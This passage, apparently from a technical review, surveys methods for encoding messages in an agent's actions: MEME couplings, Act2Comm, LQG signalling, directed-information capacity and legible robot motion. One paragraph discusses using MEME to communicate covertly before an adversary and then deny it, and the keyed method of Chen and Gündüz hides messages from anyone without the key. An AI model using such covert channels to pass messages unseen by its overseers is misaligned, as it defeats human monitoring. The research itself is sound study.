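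The receiver knows the policy and the prior, so it can build the same table and apply Bayes' rule. The action worth 3 proves the message is Y. The action worth 4 raises the probability of X to 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If the game ended here, the receiver would be correct 80% of the time.

If the same choice comes up again after the action worth 4, both players build a new table from the updated belief. The message probabilities, now 0.71 and 0.29, nearly match the action probabilities, so this second action conveys 0.78 bits. Over the two steps, the receiver learns 0.94 bits on average and guesses correctly 99% of the time. In a longer game, both players repeat this process until the trajectory ends, and the receiver then guesses the most probable message.

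### Why the average return stays the same

Sokota and colleagues prove that adding messages to the policy costs nothing further on average. Given message m, the sender takes action a with probability ν(m, a)/b(m). For someone who knows the trajectory so far but not the message, the probability of a is therefore

Σ b(m) × ν(m, a)/b(m) = Σ ν(m, a) = π(a | s)

where the sums run over messages. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so every complete trajectory is as likely as it would be under π. The expected return is therefore the same too.

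Before choosing a code, a designer can thus calculate how much task reward will be lost on average by communicating. This loss is the highest possible return in the MDP minus the return of the maximum-entropy policy. The temperature controls the loss, and the designer has to choose a temperature that suits the message priority.

The result holds only on average over messages. In the example, a sender with message X earns 4, while one with message Y earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3, or 3.4. The average is 3.7, the same as under the original policy. The result also depends on the players using the correct prior. If both treated the messages as equally likely but nine in ten were in fact Y, the sender would take the action worth 3 54% of the time instead of 30%, and would earn only 3.46 on average.

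The second guarantee is that an exact minimum entropy coupling conveys the most information possible about the message at a given step while keeping the policy's action probabilities. The message can influence the next state only through the action, so once the receiver has seen the action, the next state adds no information about the message. The receiver therefore gains I(M; A) at that step, which the coupling maximises.

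This doesn't make the whole code optimal. Once the receiver is certain of the message, the sender still randomises as the policy prescribes, losing reward without conveying anything more. In the two-step example, MEME earns 7.4 on average. A sender that took the action worth 3 only at the first step, and only when the message was Y, would earn 7.5 and never be misunderstood.

Sokota and colleagues also offer no comparable proof that a maximum-entropy policy is the best starting point, and their one-state example shows that it need not be. With all three actions available, MEME performs as follows:

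| Temperature | Probabilities of actions worth 4, 3, 0 | Average return | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98%, 2%, 0% | 3.98 | 52% |
| 1 | 72%, 27%, 1% | 3.68 | 78% |
| 3.1 | 50%, 36%, 14% | 3.09 | 100% |

The hand-made code earns 3.5 with perfect decoding. MEME needs a high temperature to match the code's accuracy, and at that temperature the sender often takes the worthless action. But a hand-made code is easy to find only in very small games. MEME's advantage is that it divides the problem in two, so a standard learning algorithm can look for the policy without considering any code.

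Sokota and colleagues suggest that agents could use MEME to communicate in front of an adversary and then deny having done so, because MEME doesn't change the overall action probabilities. The denial would be plausible only if the adversary expected the agent to follow the randomised policy anyway. An adversary who knew the policy and the coupling method could decode the trajectory as the receiver does, unless the sender had encrypted the message first.

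### The gridworld, Cartpole and Pong experiments

In the first of the 2022 experiments, the sender had to cross a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite one within eight moves. Success earned a reward of 1 and failure earned 0. The shortest route takes six moves, and there are 20 such routes. Another 296 routes reach the corner for the first time on the eighth move. All of these routes earn the same reward, so a good enough code could convey any of a few hundred messages without losing any reward. The experiment tests whether an algorithm can find such a code.

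Sokota and colleagues compared MEME with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that saw the message and earned a final bonus of ζ times the probability of its receiver's best guess. The baseline's perfect receiver calculated the exact probability of every message from the sender's current policy, in both training and testing. The message sets ranged from 8 to 128 equally likely messages. With 8 or 32 messages, both methods achieved optimal or nearly optimal returns and accuracy. With 128, the baseline conveyed the message only slightly more than half the time, while MEME remained optimal or close to it.

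The baseline had a perfect receiver, so poor decoding cannot explain its failure. The sender had not found a good code, which fits the argument that a signal's value depends on what the sender would do with other messages. But the results are averages over only ten runs of the game, so they are better evidence for the large gap at 128 messages than for any small differences.

The other experiments used far larger message sets. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and the message was a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels. In the Atari game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up or down, and the image had 22 × 22 pixels. There were more than 10⁷⁷ possible images for Cartpole and more than 10¹⁴⁵ for Pong. All were equally likely, so each message contained 256 bits in Cartpole and 484 in Pong. The agent had only two actions in each game, with different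 effects, so each action could convey at most 1 bit.

A table with a row for every image would be impossibly large. MEME instead divides the message into blocks and keeps a separate belief about each. At each step, it couples the action with the most uncertain block. The average return still equals the policy's as long as the blocks are independent, but each step may no longer convey as much information as possible.

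Without noise, MEME conveyed the images perfectly in both games while earning the maximum expected return. In Cartpole it did so at three temperatures spanning several orders of magnitude. It may have succeeded even at the highest temperature because letting the pole fall ends the game, and with it any chance of collecting more entropy. An agent that optimizes almost only for entropy therefore still benefits from keeping the pole up.

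Sokota and colleagues then added actuator noise, so the environment sometimes replaced the sender's action with a random one, and the receiver saw only the action carried out. In Cartpole, the agent kept its maximum return but the image acquired wrong pixels, while in Pong the image still arrived perfectly but the agent lost points. When the environment replaced 5% of actions, the damage to the Cartpole image was hard to see at one of the temperatures, and the Pong agent still won roughly 80% of its games. At 50%, MEME could neither play well nor convey a clear image in either game. The proof that each step conveys as much as possible doesn't cover this kind of noise, so these results show only that the method can tolerate some of it.

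### Better couplings

Finding an exact minimum entropy coupling is NP-hard, so the 2022 experiments used an approximation whose joint entropy is at most 1 bit above the minimum. Compton, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier*, proved a better bound for a greedy method. The method repeatedly pairs the largest remaining probabilities of the two distributions, gives the pair the smaller of the two values and subtracts that value from both.

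For example, suppose the belief assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three messages, and the policy assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three actions. The greedy method first pairs the most likely message with the most likely action, giving an entry of 0.5. It then splits the second message's 0.4 equally between the two less likely actions. Finally, it pairs the least likely message with the remaining 0.1 of the most likely action. Under this coupling, observing the action removes on average 0.97 of the 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the message.

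Compton and colleagues showed that the greedy method always comes within about 0.53 bits of the minimum when coupling two distributions. They also found examples where the approximation used in the 2022 experiments does worse than that bound, which gives designers a reason to prefer the greedy method.

Even the better bound, however, is weak for agents with few actions. A choice between two actions conveys at most 1 bit, so a method guaranteed to come within 1 bit of the best might convey nothing. In the example with action probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the best coupling conveys only 0.40 bits, so a method guaranteed to come within 0.53 bits of it might also convey nothing. The evidence that MEME works in Cartpole and Pong therefore comes from the experiments, with little support from these bounds.

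Compton (2025), in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings*, removed this limit in principle. His algorithm comes within any chosen ε of the minimum, and its running time is polynomial in the number of outcomes when ε and the number of distributions are fixed. It rounds the probabilities to a limited set of values, splits large ones in half until they are comparable in size to smaller ones, and then searches systematically over ways to pair them. But the exponent in its running time grows faster than 1/ε². Compton considers the algorithm too slow for most applications, so the greedy method remains the practical choice. He expects that even exact methods, which take exponential time, will sometimes be faster than his algorithm.

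### Messages with structure

Dividing a message into independent blocks suits random images but not text, in which each word changes the probabilities of the next. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) introduced ARIMEC, a method for such messages. It arranges all possible messages in a tree, in which each node is a beginning that several messages share. At each step, it selects the node with the most uncertainty about what follows and couples the action with the possible continuations, including the possibility that the message doesn't begin this way. If the actions make that possibility likely, the method moves back up the tree and tries another branch.

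The tree can be enormous, but the method can skip most of it by using upper bounds on the uncertainty in whole branches. In practice it often examines only one or two nodes per step, though there is no proof that the search is always fast.

ARIMEC made it possible to send text generated by the language model GPT-2 through Cartpole and Pong. The experimenters trained policies for each game at two temperatures, and both achieved perfect scores in 100 out of 100 games. The scores stayed perfect when the policies sent messages, both with ARIMEC and with the earlier block method, which treated all tokens (words or parts of words) as equally likely. But ARIMEC decoded substantially fewer messages incorrectly, as expected, since predictable text contains less information than random tokens and so takes fewer actions to convey. The block method also lost the guarantee about average return, because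 real messages don't follow its assumed prior. The perfect scores suggest that this did no harm in these two games, where the policies could change their actions somewhat without lowering their scores.

The same paper introduces a technique called merging, which reduces the capacity wasted when several actions have the same meaning. Suppose three actions have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the sender has one bit to convey. It can assign the first two actions to one value of the bit and the third to the other. The policy still requires the sender to randomise between the first two actions, but that choice conveys nothing. With merging, the sender uses the choice to convey another part of the message, which recovers half a bit on average.

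### A sender that sees only part of the message

In the original game, the sender knows the full message from the start. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (Ebrahimi, Chen and Khisti, 2024) separates the source of the message from the agent that acts. The source sees the message, but at each step it can send the agent only a signal with at most R bits of entropy. The agent couples this signal with its action. The source then sees the agent's action, updates its belief about what the receiver knows and chooses the next signal based on that belief.

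To compress the message, the source must assign groups of messages to the same signal. The proposed method repeatedly tries merging the two least likely groups, then the two most likely ones, until the entropy fits the limit. It conveys at most h(p₂) fewer bits than the best possible method, where p₂ is the probability of the second most likely message and h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. This gap is small when there are many messages and none is very likely.

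The baseline ignores the messages' probabilities and divides the list into equal-sized groups. Suppose four messages have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the limit is 1.6 bits. The proposed method merges only the last two messages and conveys 1.57 bits, while the baseline puts two messages in each group and conveys 0.88 bits.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested both methods on an 8 × 8 grid where moves sometimes went sideways. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 1 in a trap, and each step reduced the value of later rewards by 5%. The source drew one of several hundred equally likely messages, and each result was an average over 200 games. As the temperature rose, the agent took longer to reach the goal and earned less, but the receiver decoded more messages correctly. This trade-off was absent from the small grid, where any route of up to eight moves earned the same reward. With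 a looser limit on the signal, the receiver became confident sooner. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that their compression method improved on equal-sized groups.

### What the players have to share

All these methods assume that sender and receiver have the same interests. In the example with messages X and Y, a sender that maximized only its own return would always encode X, because X earns 4 and Y only 3.4. Giving up reward to encode Y is not evidence that Y is true, because the loss comes only from the code, whereas in Spence's model the cost of a signal depends on the sender's type.

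The receiver must also know the sender's policy, the prior and the exact procedure for constructing couplings, including how it breaks ties. For example, exchanging the roles of X and Y in the table gives a coupling with the same entropy. If the sender used one version and the receiver the other, the receiver would guess correctly only 20% of the time, rather than 80%. In a longer game, a mismatch at one step would also give the players different beliefs, so they would construct different tables at later steps.

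Finally, the receiver has to see the whole trajectory, including the actions. Even with actuator noise, it saw which action the environment carried out. Wu and colleagues drop this requirement and let their receiver see only the states.

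## Communicating when the receiver sees only the states

Suppose the cleaning robot is back on the wet floor, where the caretaker sees only its positions and one step in ten slides opposite to the direction the robot steered. MEME only has to compress the message into the policy's random choices, because its receiver sees every action. The slides make the robot's channel noisy, so it must also add redundancy for the caretaker to recover the message.

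If the robot sends a bit by steering once, the caretaker misreads it 10% of the time. If it steers the same way three times and the caretaker takes a majority vote, the error falls to 2.8%, but each bit now takes three steps. Reducing the error further by repetition would take more and more steps per bit. Claude Shannon proved that better codes avoid this. Every noisy channel has a capacity, and at any rate below it, the probability of error can approach zero as the code gets longer. For a left-or-right choice that is misread 10% of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits per step.

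### The task as a channel

Wu and colleagues treat the MDP as the channel. The action A is the input, the next state S′ is the output, and the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) describe the noise. The current state S determines which outputs each action can produce. Because the sender sees every new state too, it always knows what the receiver has observed. A code that spreads k bits over n steps has a rate of k/n.

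Without a reward floor, the capacity is

C = max I(A; S′ | S) = max [ H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A) ]

where the maximum is over policies. This is the mutual information between the action and the next state for a receiver who knows the current state. The term H(S′ | S, A) is the uncertainty due to the noise alone.

For most channels with memory, the known capacity formulas involve infinitely long sequences. This one involves a single step and a stationary random policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. That is surprising, because a sender could base each action on everything that has happened so far.

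The proof splits the information in a long state sequence into one term per step, which depends only on the probability of each state-action pair at that step. For any policy that uses the full history, some policy that uses only the current state and the time gives the same probabilities, so using the history can't increase the information. Choosing action probabilities to maximize the total information is then an MDP with information as the reward, and a stationary policy solves it. The stationarity result assumes that, under any fixed rule for choosing actions, the agent eventually enters the same recurring set of states wherever it starts.

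The random policy describes how the sender behaves on average over messages. It isn't a code, because it doesn't take the message as an input. For any particular message, the sender still has to follow a code.

### Capacity under a reward floor

To add the reward floor, Wu and colleagues describe a policy by its occupation measure w(s, a), the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. A table of such shares is possible in the MDP if its entries are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

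Σ w(s, a) = Σ w(s′, a′) T(s | s′, a′) for every state s

where the left-hand sum runs over actions and the right-hand one over all pairs of states and actions. The condition says that the agent enters each state as often as it occupies it. The policy follows from the table, since π(a | s) is w(s, a) divided by the total for state s.

The average reward is Σ w(s, a) R(s, a), which is linear in w. The capacity under a reward floor V is therefore the solution of

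maximise I(A; S′ | S) subject to Σ w(s, a) R(s, a) ≥ V

over all possible tables w. Wu and colleagues prove that the information is a concave function of w, so the problem has no false peaks and standard methods can solve it.

They also calculate how the information changes when the agent spends slightly more time on a particular state and action. The rate of change is

Σ T(s′ | s, a) log₂ [ T(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s) ]

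where P(s′ | s) is the probability of s′ for an observer who knows the policy but not the action. This quantity is a relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. An action is thus informative to the extent that its consequences differ from what the receiver expects.

The frontier C(V), the curve of capacity against the reward floor, is concave too. Averaging the best tables for two different floors gives a possible table that earns the average of the two rewards and conveys at least the average of the two amounts of information. So as the designer lowers the floor, each further unit of reward given up adds at most as much capacity as the one before.

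When the frontier is concave, a designer can trace the same curve either by maximising the information subject to a floor on the reward, or by maximising the information plus the reward times a fixed weight. For the robot with one new fact per trip, by contrast, no weight made the coin-tossing policy the only best one.

### The price of the first bit

In a two-state MDP where the action sets the next state, suppose action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. A policy that takes action 1 with probability p earns p per step on average. The receiver can infer every action from the next state, so each step conveys h(p) bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. If the sender must earn an average reward of at least V, where V is above 1/2, the capacity is h(V), because the sender conveys the most by taking action 0 as often as that minimum allows.

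If the next state flips with probability 0.1 while the reward still depends on the chosen action, the next state is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and the capacity is h(0.1 + 0.8V) − h(0.1).

| Reward floor V | Capacity without noise | Reward lost per bit | Capacity with 10% flips | Reward lost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.12 | 0.02 bits | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.21 | 0.21 bits | 0.47 |
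| 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.31 | 0.41 bits | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.53 bits | 0.94 |

Without noise, the sender loses very little reward by conveying its first bits. When the reward floor V is 0.99, the sender deviates to action 0 once in a hundred steps, and each deviation conveys about 8 bits because the receiver learns from its timing. Each deviation conveys more when deviations are rarer, so the reward lost per bit approaches zero as V approaches 1.

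With noise, the receiver sees state 0 on about one step in ten even if the sender never takes action 0. The receiver therefore can't be sure whether a visit to state 0 was deliberate, and a deliberate deviation conveys at most 2.5 bits, however rare it is. As a result, the reward lost per bit is always at least 0.39.

The same calculation works for any MDP with a single best action in each state. Suppose the agent occasionally takes action a in state s instead of the best action a*. Each deviation costs V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where a task without end requires values measured relative to the long-run average reward. It conveys at most D bits, where D is the relative entropy of the next state under a compared with the next state under a*. The price of the first bit is the lowest value of

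(V*(s) − Q*(s, a)) / D

over the states that the best policy keeps visiting and the other actions available there. In the example, the cost is 1 and D is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or 2.54.

If a deviation can lead to a state that the best action never produces, D is infinite and the sender can communicate the first bits with almost no loss of reward, despite the noise. Lucky Wheel, one of the test tasks of Wu and colleagues, is an example. A player turns a wheel with three regions, which earn 5, −5 and 0, clockwise or anticlockwise. With probability 0.2, the wheel doesn't move. The best policy alternates between the regions worth 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 per step. The noise never turns the wheel from the best region to the worst, so one such turn in a thousand steps would stand out.

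Whenever Lucky Wheel moves, the receiver can tell which direction was chosen. Random turns therefore convey 0.8 bits per step, the most this task allows, but they reduce the average reward to zero. If the average reward must be at least 2, solving the programme gives a capacity of about 0.35 bits.

### Act2Comm

The programme gives a limit but no code that approaches it. Wu and colleagues therefore built Act2Comm, a pair of neural networks that learn to encode messages in actions and decode them from states. The designer first chooses a target policy that earns enough reward. The encoder then learns to vary the agent's behaviour with the message while staying close to that policy.

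The encoder can't predict which states will come up, so it writes a table for the coming steps that lists an action for every possible state. The agent looks up its current state and takes the listed action. The encoder encodes the message in blocks of three bits, taking the earlier states and actions into account before each new block. The decoder reads the complete sequence of states.

Training minimises the decoding error plus λ times a measure of how far the agent's action frequencies depart from the target policy. Because the actions and the environment's responses are discrete, the usual training method can't calculate how a small change in the encoder affects the decoder's guess. Act2Comm therefore adds a third network, the critic, which learns to predict the decoder's output from the encoder's. The encoder trains on the critic's predictions, then the decoder trains while the encoder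 stays fixed, and the two steps repeat. The agent doesn't need the critic after training.

In Lucky Wheel, a large λ makes the agent copy the best deterministic policy, and the decoder then gets half the bits wrong, no better than guessing. With 12-bit messages, Act2Comm got about 1.2% of bits wrong at a rate of 1/2, 0.1% at 1/3 and 0.003% at 1/5. All three rates are below the limit of 0.8, so longer codes could in principle remove the errors.

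Wu and colleagues also tried a random target policy that turns the wheel one way 70% of the time and the other way 30%, with the preferred direction depending on the region. Act2Comm got about 4% of bits wrong at a rate of 1/4 and 0.3% at 1/5, with almost no loss of reward relative to that policy. The same policy could support up to 0.71 bits per step, so the learned code is still far from the limit.

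In Catch the Ball, a board moves along the bottom of a 3 × 3 grid to catch falling balls. Each catch earns 5 and each miss loses 5. The highest average reward is about 1.66 per step, from catching a ball every third step. When the board always moved as intended, Act2Comm communicated 0.2 bits per step without errors at an average reward of 1.5, which means missing about one ball in 20. Allowing one wrong bit in 10,000 raised the average reward to 1.6 at the same rate. When one in five attempted moves failed, Act2Comm communicated fewer bits per step at the same reliability.

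A hand-made code could avoid this loss, which Wu and colleagues present as minor. The board makes three moves per ball and needs at most two to reach the right column. The spare move can convey at least one bit per ball, or a third of a bit per step, without causing a miss. Act2Comm doesn't fully exploit the spare move because its training penalises every departure from the target policy, including harmless ones.

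The loss was larger in a third task, Erratic Robot, in which a robot collects goods on a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles. Each move has a 20% chance of causing an extra, unintended step. Error-free communication at a rate of 1/5 reduced the average reward from 0.753 to 0.45.

Letting the encoder see earlier states and actions substantially reduced errors in Lucky Wheel. History doesn't raise the capacity, but capacity concerns codes of unlimited length. In a short code, a sender that knows the receiver has just seen a misleading state can compensate for it.

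### The same behaviour for every message

Both Act2Comm and MEME match the chosen policy only on average over messages. This is a drawback if the sender repeats one message indefinitely, as when a company marks a trained policy with an identifier to recognise stolen copies. If that identifier requires actions that reduce reward, the loss recurs every time the agent sends it.

In *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness*, Chen and Gündüz (2026) require the agent to follow the policy's exact action probabilities in every state, whatever the message is. They make communication possible by giving both players the same stream of random numbers, which the players can generate from a secret key. Without this shared stream, an action would carry no information about the message, because its distribution is the same for every message.

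At each step, the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible messages in proportion to the receiver's current belief. It takes the midpoint of its own message's segment, adds the shared random number and, if the result exceeds 1, subtracts 1. The final point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval. The sender then divides the interval among the actions in proportion to the policy's probabilities and takes the action whose segment contains the point.

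In the earlier example, messages X and Y are equally likely, and the policy takes actions worth 4 and 3 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The points for X and Y are always half the interval apart. For 60% of the shared random numbers, the points fall in different actions' segments, so the action identifies the message. For the other 40%, both messages lead to the same action and the receiver learns nothing. If the next state reveals the action, the receiver learns 0.6 bits on average, compared with 0.40 bits under MEME's coupling. The sender now earns an average of 3.7 for either message, whereas MEME's sender earned 4 for X and 3.4 for Y.

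To someone without the key, any given trajectory would be equally likely whichever message was sent, so the states would reveal nothing about the message. Chen and Gündüz prove that, under mild conditions, the receiver's probability of error approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer. In their experiments, the method also worked when the players had only an estimate of the transition probabilities.

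### Adding a signal to a control input

Many control tasks have continuous states and actions, such as a drone that holds its position in gusty wind. A standard model is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) system. With a single state variable x, it is

x_{t+1} = c x_t + b u_t + w_t

where u is the control input and w is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The controller pays a cost of q x² + g u² at each step, so it wants to keep x near zero without using large inputs. The lowest possible long-run average cost is J*, and an input of the form u = −Kx achieves it.

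Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, let the controller exceed J* by at most Δ while it sends a message to a receiver who also sees x. They prove that the capacity is

C(Δ) = ½ log₂ [ 1 + Δ / (J* + gσ²/b²) ]

The term gσ²/b² is what the inputs would cost if the controller had to produce the noise itself.

When c, b, q, g and σ² all equal 1, J* is about 1.62. A cost 10% above J* allows a capacity of 0.04 bits per step, and twice J* allows 0.35 bits. A full bit per step would raise the cost to nearly six times J*. Because Gaussian noise could have produced any signal the receiver sees, even the first bits add to the cost, here at a rate of about 3.6 units per bit.

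The best input is −Kx_t + s, where s is a Gaussian signal that encodes the message and is independent of the state. The receiver knows K and sees both x_t and x_{t+1}, so it can calculate x_{t+1} − (c − bK)x_t. This equals bs + w, the signal plus noise, so any code for an ordinary Gaussian channel will work. For the controller, s is extra noise that raises the cost in proportion to the variance of s.

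A designer can therefore solve the control problem first and add a code afterwards without losing capacity. The proof relies on the control cost depending only on means and variances. Among signals with a given variance, a Gaussian one has the highest entropy, so no other signal conveys more at the same cost. *Capacity Achieving Distributions & Information Lossless Randomized Strategies for Feedback Channels with Memory* (2016) had already described how the predictable part of the input controls the system and the random part transmits.

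For systems with several inputs, Chen and Gunduz divide the permitted extra control cost among different directions of the input by water-filling. This standard method puts more of the signal where the noise is weak and disturbing the system adds little to the control cost, and it leaves poor directions unused. Their formula chooses the signal in each direction independently. But if the control cost links the directions, a signal with correlated components can convey more at the same control cost, so the formula gives only a lower bound on how much information can be conveyed.

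The separation between control and communication fails when the controller and the receiver each see the state through their own noise. Both must estimate the state, and the gain K affects their estimation errors as well as the cost. The gain that is best for control may leave the receiver with a noisier channel. Chen and Gunduz find the highest rate for inputs that add a Gaussian signal to a linear function of the controller's estimate, but they can't show that such inputs are optimal. In Witsenhausen's related problem, where one controller's input affects what another observes, a nonlinear policy outperforms the best linear one.

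### Directed information and control-coding capacity

When nobody sees the state exactly, a single step no longer contains everything relevant, so the capacity formula has to use whole sequences. Ordinary mutual information between the actions and the observations would be misleading. Suppose the observations are fair coin tosses that the agent can't influence, and each action copies the previous observation. The mutual information between the two sequences is then almost one bit per step, even though the actions convey no information to the receiver.

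Directed information counts only influence from the actions to the observations:

I(Aⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(A₁…A_t; Y_t | Y₁…Y_{t−1})

Each term measures how much information the actions up to step t give about the observation Y_t, beyond what earlier observations gave. In the coin-tossing example, every term is zero. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko, who studied two-way communication in the 1960s and applied his measures to the behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey gave the definition its present form in 1990 and showed that it sets an upper limit on the capacity of channels with feedback. When both players see the state of an MDP, directed information reduces to the sum of the one-step terms that Wu and colleagues maximise.

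In *Signalling and Control in Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Charalambous and Louka (2024) use directed information to characterise what they call control-coding capacity, the highest rate of reliable signalling when the average control cost may not exceed a limit κ. The controller sees only noisy observations of the state, and the receiver sees the same observations but not the control inputs. The capacity can be positive only if κ exceeds the lowest cost of controlling the system without signalling.

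They also ask the reverse question of how much reward a controller must give up to signal at a given rate C. If κ(C) is the lowest average cost at that rate, the controller gives up κ(C) − κ(0). In the two-state example without noise, signalling at 0.47 bits per step reduces reward by 0.1 units per step.

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Charalambous and Louka find that the best strategy uses two Kalman filters, which update an estimate of the state after each observation. One gives the controller's estimate, and the other gives the receiver's, which is less precise because the receiver doesn't know the inputs. A form of separation still holds, since the part of the input that depends on the receiver's estimate solves an ordinary control problem. The designer then chooses the rest of the input to convey as much information as possible within the cost limit.

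Rips and Sabag (2025), in *Communication over LQG Control Systems*, use a similar strategy to make the capacity computable. Their input has three parts:

- a control term based on the receiver's estimate, which carries no message because the receiver can calculate it
- a multiple of the difference between the controller's estimate and the receiver's
- a fresh random signal.

The difference between the estimates can carry the whole message. In one example, the controller's input directly affects both the next state and the current measurement, and the best strategy uses no fresh random signal. The controller puts the message into its first input, then keeps sending corrections to the receiver's estimate of the state, and these corrections gradually reveal the message. With a different input strength, the best strategy does use a fresh random signal, and Rips and Sabag know of no explicit code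 that reaches capacity in that case.

Their main result is an upper bound on the capacity, which standard software can calculate by convex optimisation. They prove that the bound equals the capacity for systems with one state variable, one input and one output, apart from some special cases. They have no general proof for larger systems, but the strategies they extracted from the bound reached the bound in every example they simulated.

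*Information-Theoretic Meta Dynamic Programming for Signalling and Control of POMDPs* (Charalambous, Louka and Stavrou, 2026) extends control-coding capacity with a dynamic programme, which works backwards from the last step to maximise directed information minus a weight times the control cost. A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only noisy observations of the state.

The programme has to keep track of two things. The first is the controller's belief about the hidden state, based on all past actions and observations. The receiver can't reconstruct that belief because it doesn't know the actions, but it can use the observations to form a probability distribution over the beliefs the controller might hold. This distribution is the second. Charalambous and colleagues prove that the best action probabilities depend on the past only through these two things.

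Suppose the robot on the wet floor has only a blurred view of its own position and is 80% sure that it is on the left. The caretaker sees the same blurred view but doesn't know which way the robot steered, so they might think it equally likely that the robot is 80% sure or 40% sure. This uncertainty about the robot's belief affects what the caretaker can infer from the next observation.

If the robot stops signalling and follows a fixed rule, the caretaker can work out every action from the observations and so knows the robot's belief exactly. The programme then becomes the usual one for a POMDP. While the robot is signalling, the calculation is much harder. Even with two hidden states, where the robot's belief is a single number between 0 and 1, the programme needs a value for every probability distribution over such numbers. Charalambous and colleagues leave numerical algorithms for solving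 it to future work.

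## Revealing or hiding a goal through behaviour

The codes in the last two sections work only for a receiver who knows the sender's procedure. But people can often work out what someone is doing without knowing a code. A caretaker who sees the cleaning robot heading for the kitchen door will expect it to clean the kitchen, because a robot bound for the office would have no reason to go that way. If the caretaker assumes that the robot pursues some goal fairly efficiently, they can use Bayes' rule to infer which one. A robot that anticipates this can reveal its goal sooner by choosing a path that would be inefficient for any other goal. Roboticists call such behaviour legible.

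### Inferring a goal from a path

Suppose the hall floor has square tiles. The office door is four tiles straight ahead of the robot, and the kitchen door is four tiles ahead and three to the right. At each step, the robot moves to one of the eight neighbouring tiles. A straight step has a cost of 1 and a diagonal step has a cost of 1.41, in proportion to the distance. The minimum path cost is 4 to the office and 5.24 to the kitchen.

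Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who thinks that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. Let D_G(x) be the lowest cost of reaching goal G from position x. If the robot started at S and has reached Q at a cost of c, the observer's belief is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−c − D_G(Q)) / exp(−D_G(S))

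The fraction compares the best complete path to G that begins with the robot's observed movement with the best path to G from the start. The formula uses only these best paths, whereas an exact calculation would add up all possible paths. Since c is the same for every goal, it cancels, and the belief depends on how much closer the robot has come to each goal.

If the robot first steps diagonally to the left, its distance to the office falls from 4 to 3.41, while its distance to the kitchen stays at 5.24. The odds in favour of the office become exp(0.59), or 1.8 to 1, so a caretaker who began with even odds is now 64% sure that the robot is going to the office. A step straight ahead would have brought the robot closer to both doors by the same amount, leaving the odds even.

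| Path to the office | Cost | Belief in office after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 4 | 50% | 64% | 76% |
| Swinging one tile to the left | 4.83 | 64% | 76% | 85% |
| Swinging two tiles to the left | 5.66 | 64% | 85% | 85% |

All three paths reach the office at the fourth step. The smaller detour loses 0.83 in reward, and the caretaker reaches each level of confidence one step sooner. The larger detour loses another 0.83 but improves the caretaker's belief only at the second step. Each loss equals the value gap of one diagonal step to the left.

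A robot bound for the kitchen can reveal its goal without losing any reward. It needs three diagonal steps to the right and one straight step, in any order. If it starts with a diagonal step, the caretaker becomes 70% sure of the kitchen, but the caretaker learns nothing about the goal if it starts with the straight step.

A step to the left suggests the office because it is less wasteful on the way to the office than on the way to the kitchen. The players therefore couldn't swap the meanings of left and right, as they could in an agreed code.

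### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that legibility and predictability can conflict. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. On the tiled floor, the straight path to the office is the most predictable and the least legible of the three.

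Dragan and Srinivasa measure legibility by the observer's average belief in the true goal along the path, giving more weight to earlier moments. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the first three steps, the paths in the table score 0.59, 0.72 and 0.75. Their algorithm starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. When a robot hand reaches for the right-hand of two objects, the path swings out to the right. Animators exaggerate movements in the same way, although nobody programmed the algorithm to exaggerate.

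An online experiment with 432 people tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored nothing for a wrong answer and more for an earlier correct one. The legible motions earned an average score of 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random times would have earned 2.5. Other participants rated how well the motion matched their expectations on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the predictable motions 0.8 points higher on average. Both effects were statistically significant but small, and HERB's supposedly predictable motion matched expectations no better than its legible one.

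Exaggeration can also go too far. In a simple scene with two goals, the legibility score keeps rising as the path swings wider, so the algorithm would never stop. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the path's cost. In a second experiment with 297 participants, legibility improved as they raised this limit, but only up to a middle value. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. With a limit eight times the middle value, people were less confident about the goal and more likely to think that the robot was heading for neither object. The inference formula cannot capture that reaction because it includes only the listed goals.

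### Observer-aware MDPs

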